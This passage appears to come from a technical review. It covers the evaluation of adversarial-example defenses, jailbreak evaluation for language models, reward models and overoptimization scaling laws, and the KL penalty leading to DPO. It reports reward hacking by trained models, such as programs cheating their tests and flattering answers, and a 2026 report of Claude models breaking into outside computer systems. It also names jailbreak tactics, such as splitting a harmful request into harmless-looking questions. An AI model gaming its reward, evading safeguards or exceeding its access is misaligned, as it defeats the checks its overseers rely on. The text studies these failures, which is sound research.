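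A real distilled network is not an exact rescaled copy of an ordinary one, so this had to be tested. After Carlini and Wagner corrected for the inflated scores, their attack succeeded on 96.4% of digit images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that distillation also withstood the fast gradient sign method, but this was weak evidence because that method also relies on the gradient. Carlini and Wagner's second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded on distilled networks every time. It also found that adversarial examples made for an ordinary network could fool a distilled one. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

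### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues found a fault similar to defensive distillation's in seven of the nine defenses from 2018. They called it obfuscated gradients and distinguished three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step with no usable slope. For example, if a defense rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value. The calculated gradient is therefore zero, even though a slightly larger change could alter the classification.

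Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they process an image. A gradient calculated from one run reflects only that run's choices, so an attack that relies on it may fail on the next run, even if a different change to the image would fool the classifier under nearly all the random choices.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. The gradient of a chain of steps is a product with one factor per step, so 100 factors of 0.5 give about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 100 factors of 2 give about 10³⁰. Gradients this small or large don't help an attacker choose a sensible change to the image or measure how far the image is from the border of its class.

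The table gives one defense of each type.

| Defense | Type of gradient | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy on re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, on ImageNet images that the network normally classifies correctly | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to remove harmful changes before classification, on CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

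Thermometer encoding replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding gave no measurable benefit on its own. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy near 50%, and adding the encoding lowered it because the network then trained against a weak attack. In the original results, images altered to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while attacks aimed directly at the defended network left it at 80%. An attacker with full access to the defended network could have used the same altered images, so the network's accuracy under attack could not have been higher than 67%.

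The two defenses without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

### Standards, adaptive attacks and a benchmark

These failures made clear what a test of a defense actually measures. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly whatever allowed change an attacker makes. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. A failed attack shows only that this attack found nothing, so accuracy under attack can overstate robustness but never understate it. Some defenses come with a mathematical proof, or certificate, that no allowed change will alter the network's answer for a given image. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower limit, so

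certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if it survives all of them gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, when the real figure is zero.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that follow from similar reasoning. An attacker who may make larger changes can still make small ones, so raising the limit on changes should never lower the attack's success rate. With no limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, so every classifier should fail. If an experiment breaks one of these rules, the attack is faulty.

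In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), including Papernot, who had led the work on defensive distillation, turned such lessons into general standards. They asked researchers to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, because without this a claim of robustness is often impossible to disprove. They also asked researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense after it is complete. Random testing is no substitute, because a fault that affects one input in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million random trials. The guidelines end with a long checklist, which they called "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warned readers against following blindly.

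The field also gained a shared benchmark, *RobustBench*, for which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran the same set of four attacks on every network and published a public ranking. They excluded networks that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimization loop while classifying. These exclusions closely match the three types of obfuscated gradient. They acknowledged that the exclusions could bias the ranking, since randomness can sometimes improve robustness, but they preferred a narrower benchmark with reliable results. The benchmark also accepts results from adaptive attacks, because developers could otherwise tune their defenses to the four standard ones. According to Bunzel, RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

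### The same mistake in 2020

Better standards did not prevent the mistake from recurring. Hardly any defenses had been tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defenses recently published at leading conferences, and their attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. One defense kept only the strongest activations in each layer, which made the output jump unpredictably when the image changed slightly. Its accuracy under attack fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

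Another defense had reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same plain gray square, so no classifier can tell them apart. The defense's authors and reviewers should have seen that the reported accuracy was suspect. Athalye and colleagues had already warned about results of this kind.

In his review *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini wrote that the defenses were "failing in just the same way as before", mostly by making the gradient hard to follow. He was most worried that the papers argued at length that they had avoided this problem. He gave three reasons. Good tests are hard to design. Each major conference received fifty to a hundred defense papers, too many for the qualified reviewers. Authors also had little to gain from a thorough test, because someone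 who breaks their own defense after six months of work usually has nothing to publish.

The full study's findings are more varied than the review suggests. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the original tests had a separate flaw, in that the attack pursued a goal that did not reliably produce a misclassification, so even a perfect search could have failed. No single strategy broke all thirteen defenses, so the researchers doubted that anyone could automate adaptive testing. But they needed no new techniques, and concluded that the problem was "methodological rather than technical".

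### Networks or measurement?

The idea of obfuscated gradients meets most of the tests for general understanding. It explains why very different defenses seemed to work and why they failed, and it provided warning signs that also applied to defenses invented later. However, it mainly explains why measurements of robustness were misleading. Mathematical functions in general can have a zero gradient close to a border, and this does not explain why image classifiers have adversarial examples.

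Theories about networks depend on measurements, so this kind of understanding still matters for them. If the 0.5% result had held up, it would have been strong evidence that overconfident training on plain labels causes adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues also needed a truly robust network to separate robust features from fragile ones, and a distilled network would probably have misled them.

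Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks, but they don't show that a classifier is secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within a certain distance of an image. The answer may be wrong, and the image may already be an adversarial example. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image would be certified for all of them. Certification methods that trace the effect of every allowed change through the network also need much more computation as networks grow.

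### Whether the lessons carry over to language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in another paper titled *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. An image attack can change the image only within a numerical limit, and it succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers rarely limit what the attacker may write. Gradients are less useful because text consists of separate symbols, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Developers may also update a commercial model without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

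Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defense that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score while missing the harmful answers that the judge misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise concludes that such judges do not measure robustness reliably.

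Some of the warning signs for image classifiers therefore don't apply to language models. A gradient-based attack that does worse than a human attacker is suspicious for an image classifier but normal for a language model. Defenses for language models still need to be tested against adaptive attacks, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that most are no longer tested against strong ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, regularly misses failures before release.

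There are reasons to be more optimistic. Newer models are often harder to attack than older ones, and never explaining how to build a bomb is, in one sense, a simpler task than labeling every image correctly. Rando and colleagues accept that models may be improving against typical attacks but see little progress against the worst ones. They point out that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, exactly defined problems, even if these are less realistic. One possible example is a jailbreak that can add only a fixed number of words before a request. This would restore at least one of the old checks, since raising the word limit should never make the best attack less successful.

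## Reward modeling and the measurement of overoptimization

An attacker searches for inputs that a network misjudges. Training can also find such errors without an attacker, because it reinforces any output that gets a high score, including outputs that don't deserve one. The danger is greatest when the scorer is itself a network, such as a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score outputs. Developers use reward models when they can't write a formula for what they want. These models helped turn text predictors into chatbots that follow instructions. They also let researchers measure overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy score so much that the quality it is supposed to measure gets worse.

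### A backflip without a formula

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensors will often reward behavior that the person who wrote it doesn't want. Demonstrations don't always help either, since a person can't easily show a robot with many joints and an inhuman body how to move, but people can still recognize good behavior, such as a well-executed backflip, when they see it.

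Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for any task that people can judge, even without technical training, rather than a repair for one particular fault. They hoped that it would eventually let powerful systems serve "complex human values".

Three processes run side by side. An agent acts in a simulated world, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward. Meanwhile, the program shows a person pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better one. The reward model is then trained to fit all the choices so far, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

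P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's total scores for the two clips. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the person's choice.

Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The formula gives clip 1 a probability of e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and training raises r₁ and lowers r₂ slightly. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction with a gradient almost three times as large. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities, so comparisons can show only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The same is true of chess ratings. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10%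 of the time, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%, however large the difference in scores.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, even though the agent never saw the true reward. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Atari games were harder, and in one of them the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

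When the researchers collected all the comparisons for the game Pong at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what makes play good. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the same volley repeated endlessly. Collecting new comparisons as the agent's behavior changed helped prevent this.

### From summaries to chatbots

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, including summaries of Reddit posts. Training with fresh comparisons again helped, and people preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. However, the hired labelers gave high ratings to some summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so the reward model was learning the wrong standard.

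Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, instructed and monitored their labelers more closely, until labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. People then preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on their feedback to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

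*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought reward modeling to chatbots. By then the method had become a way to fix particular faults in the language model GPT-3, which often made things up, produced toxic text or ignored its instructions. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, mostly on requests from OpenAI's customers. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but bias did not improve significantly.

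The summarization work had already shown that this approach has a limit. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early reward model, varying the amount of training, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light training improved them. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further gains while people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher predictions went with worse summaries. Their later reward models had a known bias toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

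### A model in place of people

Plotting this rise and fall precisely takes more human judgments than most researchers can pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from Ouyang and colleagues, and defined its score as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

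They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a question, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization. To measure how far the chosen answers depart from the model's usual ones, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which for best-of-n has a simple formula:

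KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that two curves fit the gold score R, measured from a starting value of 0:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain from optimization, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, where R is 1.25, and returns to zero at d = a/b = 5.

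| Number of answers, n | d | True reward, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred answers, and the later decline is gradual because d grows slowly with n. Nobody could reach the last row in practice. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can move it much further from its starting point. The curve for this method peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with its own values of a and b.

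The best evidence for the best-of-n law is how well it predicted new data. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve fitted to the earlier data closely matched the new gold scores. The result is use-novel in the strictest sense, because the new data did not exist when they chose the formula. The extrapolation was smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, since d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2, but a curve of the wrong shape could easily have predicted the scores badly.

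The reinforcement learning law has weaker support. The researchers tested it by fitting the early part of each curve and extrapolating, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. The formula also can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra coefficient.

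The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which makes the laws useful for planning. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* stayed nearly constant while *b* fell as the reward model grew, so a language model could be optimized further against a larger reward model before its performance declined. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the performance of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing that divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early.

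Reinforcement learning and best-of-n can't be compared by KL divergence alone. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting any score, while a small, well-targeted change can affect the score a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead.

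One of the paper's examples illustrates the process. A model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Out of a hundred, it picked a rambling description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Most people would surely choose the sponge, so the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for a person. Single questions are also noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many of them.

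### Four ways a proxy can fail

The general idea is older than reward models. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and others later restated this as the adage that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and the length of an answer can illustrate all of them.

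- Regressional: the proxy equals the true goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky noise. Some long answers score well only because a few labelers happened to like similar ones.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal share a cause, and changing one does not change the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
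- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy. A student who knows that the examiner rewards length pads an essay deliberately.

The regressional effect has an exact formula. Let X be the true reward and Z independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0, and let the proxy be X + Z. If the proxy score is c, the expected true reward is

E[X | X + Z = c] = c × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

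If the two variances are equal, a proxy score of 4 implies an expected true reward of 2, and a proxy score of 6 implies 3. The proxy overstates the true reward, but the expected true reward still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues drew this conclusion from their data and attributed most of the fall, and most of the coefficient b, to the extremal effect. As optimization proceeds, the model's answers look less and less like the ones the reward model learned from.

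That reading is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and a different kind of noise could also produce a fall. The formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often large errors occur. With some kinds of error, optimizing the proxy further becomes useless, but if very large errors are common enough, it becomes harmful, because the highest scores come mainly from outputs that the proxy greatly overrates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a similar classification without assuming independence.

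Gao and colleagues found the two curves by trying formulas on their data, not by deriving them from any of these theories, and used the four mechanisms to interpret the result. The laws predict how much true reward to expect. The theory helps explain the shape of the curves but doesn't give values for a and b.

### When a proxy is safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines in theory whether any imperfect proxy can be safe to optimize. It defines a proxy as hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. Moving from the second policy to the first would then raise the proxy score and make the behavior worse.

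Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because any difference it registers is at least 1 point and the omitted kitchen can offset at most 1 point, so the proxy never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

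The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6. Policy B cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The two-room proxy gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, but the true rewards are 0.6 and 1.5. Because random policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts on the proxy, the reward for the kitchen can always outweigh the difference.

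Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem is general. If the available policies include a continuous range in which every probability can vary a little, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This holds even when considering only policies that score well on the proxy. If the list of policies is finite, every reward function has a different proxy that is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this second theorem, which fails in a special case where the policies differ along only one line. The first theorem is probably the relevant one for language models, because training adjusts their probabilities continuously.

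Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether or not training would ever find them. A robot that learns to wash dishes won't discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy undervalues that policy. In one set of experiments they cite, optimizing hand-written proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

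*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a later definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, that comes closer to what developers worry about. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward for a reference policy, and it calls a proxy hackable if fully optimizing it leaves the true reward below that policy's. In the best-of-n example, the true reward falls back to the starting model's level at d = 5. Between d = 2.5 and d = 5, further optimization lowers the true reward, but the result is still better than the starting model. Skalse's theorem rules out a guarantee that optimizing a proxy will never lower the true reward, so developers have to rely on knowing roughly where the true reward peaks.

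*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the same kind of definition from reward functions to the internal simulations that some agents use to plan. It proves that whenever the ranking of some policies differs between the simulation and reality, a wide range of policies will usually include some that look good in the simulation and do badly in reality. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem follows as a special case. Their second theorem has no counterpart for simulations, because an imperfect simulation can be exploitable even with finitely many policies.

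### Human judges, rubrics and checkable answers

Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall with human judges two years earlier, so it is not an artifact of the gold model. It is less certain whether human judgments follow the same formulas. Gao and colleagues warned that reward models may make correlated errors, in which case a gold model would miss some of the proxy's faults. Their setup also leaves out cases where people choose answers that only look good.

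*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It focused on how results improve with the number of comparisons, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean pattern. A formula combining a square root and a logarithm fitted well across three proxy sizes, different optimization methods and noisy labels. This is good evidence that regular laws exist outside the original experiment, although the study again used a model in place of people.

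The reinforcement learning law makes a testable prediction about fresh feedback. Suppose developers divide training into k rounds and build a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the law implies that the final reward rises by b × d × ln k. Going from one round to two adds about 0.69 × b × d, and going from two to three adds only about 0.41 × b × d. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimization but each round gains less. Many other formulas would also imply diminishing gains, so this supports the law only weakly. The survey adds that overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

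Many developers now use a language model as the judge, often with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Such a judge can be wrong about rare outputs even if it explains its verdicts. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of a model's typical answers and greatly overrates the other 1%. An expert who checks 50 typical answers will probably see at most one error. If training then raises the odds of the overrated answers a thousandfold, they make up about 91% of the output. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in tests on clinical notes and on flattering answers. Correcting the judge with expert labels on typical outputs, in some experiments by rewriting its rubric, left the reward hacking in place, but using labels on outputs that training was likely to favor reduced it.

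A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test can be misleading because the test can miss rare inputs that a search would find. Random testing had the same problem with defenses that hid their gradients. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies judges that write out their verdicts, treats accuracy on a fixed test and the quality of the resulting policy as separate measurements.

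For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with an automatic check of the answer. A check has no learned errors, but it can still be a poor proxy, as when a program passes its tests by cheating. Skalse and colleagues' theorem covers this case because it does not depend on where the proxy came from. The overoptimization laws don't transfer so easily, because their coefficients vary with a reward model's size and training data, and a fixed set of tests has neither. The true reward may also fall suddenly rather than smoothly. In some older experiments with games and simulated environments, it rose with the proxy and then collapsed, perhaps because the agent had found a new trick.

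Reward hacking remains a problem for the companies that build current systems. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually been able to avoid it in practice with some care. But in a 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. The company attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, so they are not direct evidence of reward hacking in use. However, it also said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misaligned behavior, so even a leading developer has not yet found rewards it can safely optimize without limit.

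## The KL penalty, from training patch to account of fine-tuning

If a reward isn't safe to optimize without limit, developers can restrict how far training moves the model. The KL penalty does this by lowering the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. Researchers introduced it to stop text and music generators from losing what they had learned from data, and it does that fairly well. It is a less reliable guard against errors in the reward, and some developers have dropped it. The mathematics behind the penalty has had more lasting value. It led to a new training method, and KL divergence, the measure the penalty uses, turned out to predict how much a model forgets during fine-tuning.

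### Generators that chase a score

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies were dull, and 63.3% of its notes were in excessively long runs of a single note. The researchers turned a textbook's rules for melody into a reward, and reinforcement learning cut that share to almost zero. But the rules left out most of what makes music good, and a network further trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. The original network assigned its melodies about the same probability as random notes. Networks also penalized for departing from the original kept more of that knowledge, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's.

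A similar network wrote formulas for drug-like molecules. It could raise its score by writing a long string of carbon atoms, "CCCCC...", so the researchers had to add a separate penalty for such strings.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the KL penalty to train a chatbot. They rewarded it for asking questions and for signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as cheerful words and laughter. The chatbot learned from 14,232 recorded exchanges and couldn't try out new replies during training. Without the penalty, it asked a question in every turn and always wrote replies of the maximum length, with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite. People rated it higher than the unpenalized version, but its quality ratings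 were no better than those of the original model.

The failure is easiest to see in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where one experiment rewarded a language model for text that a classifier judged to be positive. Without the penalty, the model continued every prompt shown with the same nonsense, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier gave it a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding a bonus for varied output still produced gibberish. The researchers therefore replaced the reward r for an answer y with

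R(y) = r(y) − β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the original policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty is β times the KL divergence.

The researchers gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied and the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate. It also keeps the text coherent, which mattered because they had asked people to judge only its style.

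A programming mistake showed that the penalty does little to give a model good goals. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward, but it also changed the penalty's sign in a way that kept the text natural. The model was now rewarded for text that labelers rated low, and they were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low. Overnight, it learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, however innocent the prompt.

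### The policy that solves the problem

Anyone can work out exactly which policy maximizes the penalized reward. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper policy:

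π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence D is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so J is largest when π = π*. This optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the original model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, A keeps its weight of 0.9, and B's weight becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.739. The total is 1.639, so B's new probability is 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45.

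| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

An answer whose original probability is zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

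Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that even a perfect reward would cause it. If a reward model ranked stories exactly as people do, the trained model would still tell only the top-ranked story. The gibberish in the sentiment experiment therefore had two causes. The classifier overrated nonsense, and maximizing its score favored writing only the text it rated highest.

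### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues noticed that the formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying it by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then rescaling. In the formula for π*, the original model supplies the earlier probabilities, and exp(r/β) corresponds to the probability of the evidence.

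The match is exact if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1. Suppose the original model writes text A 90% of the time and text B 10% of the time, and the chance of being inoffensive is 50% for A and 100% for B. Multiplying these probabilities gives weights of 0.45 for A and 0.10 for B, so the best policy writes A about 82% of the time. A developer would get the same proportions by filtering the original model's output, discarding every text that a judge with those probabilities found offensive. Fine-tuning and filtering, which look unrelated, can therefore have the same target.

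This reading also separates two mistakes that developers could easily confuse. They may choose the wrong target, for example because the reward is faulty, or the training may fail to reach it. Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Maximizing reward alone ruins a language model, while a method that minimizes a slightly different divergence works about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty, even though it isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning.

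That is a good argument about what keeps a model fluent and varied, but the Bayesian reading follows from algebra, so it fits every experiment with this objective and predicts little by itself. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the reward in one set of experiments rose almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The Bayesian reading also gives developers little help in choosing β.

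### Training without a reward model

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the formula hard to use directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* included the formula in 2019, but used it only as a benchmark for trained policies. The researchers estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations and reweighting them, and found that their policies fell well short of it until they trained them for longer.

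Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid computing Z. They solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β ln Z

Reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. For two answers to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel in that difference, so it can be calculated from the two policies alone. In the example with β = 0.5, B's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.45 and A's fell from 0.90 to 0.55. The calculated difference is 0.5 × [ln(0.45/0.10) − ln(0.55/0.90)], which matches the actual reward difference of 1 up to rounding.

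Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train a policy straight from human comparisons. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln [π(l)/π₀(l)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start, π equals π₀, so the predicted chance that a person prefers w is 50%. Each update makes w more likely relative to l. The update is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly, and without this weighting the model can degenerate. Developers don't have to train a separate reward model or generate new answers during training. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the KL penalty remains in the method through the original policy π₀.

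In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a conversation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable comparison. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty beat DPO on all four models trained to summarize Reddit posts, by between 0.5 and 16 percentage points. The two methods share an ideal solution under the Bradley-Terry assumption, but training on a fixed set of comparisons may not reach it. Still, the KL penalty was added to prevent gibberish, and the formula that came with it led to a practical method that its early users had not foreseen.

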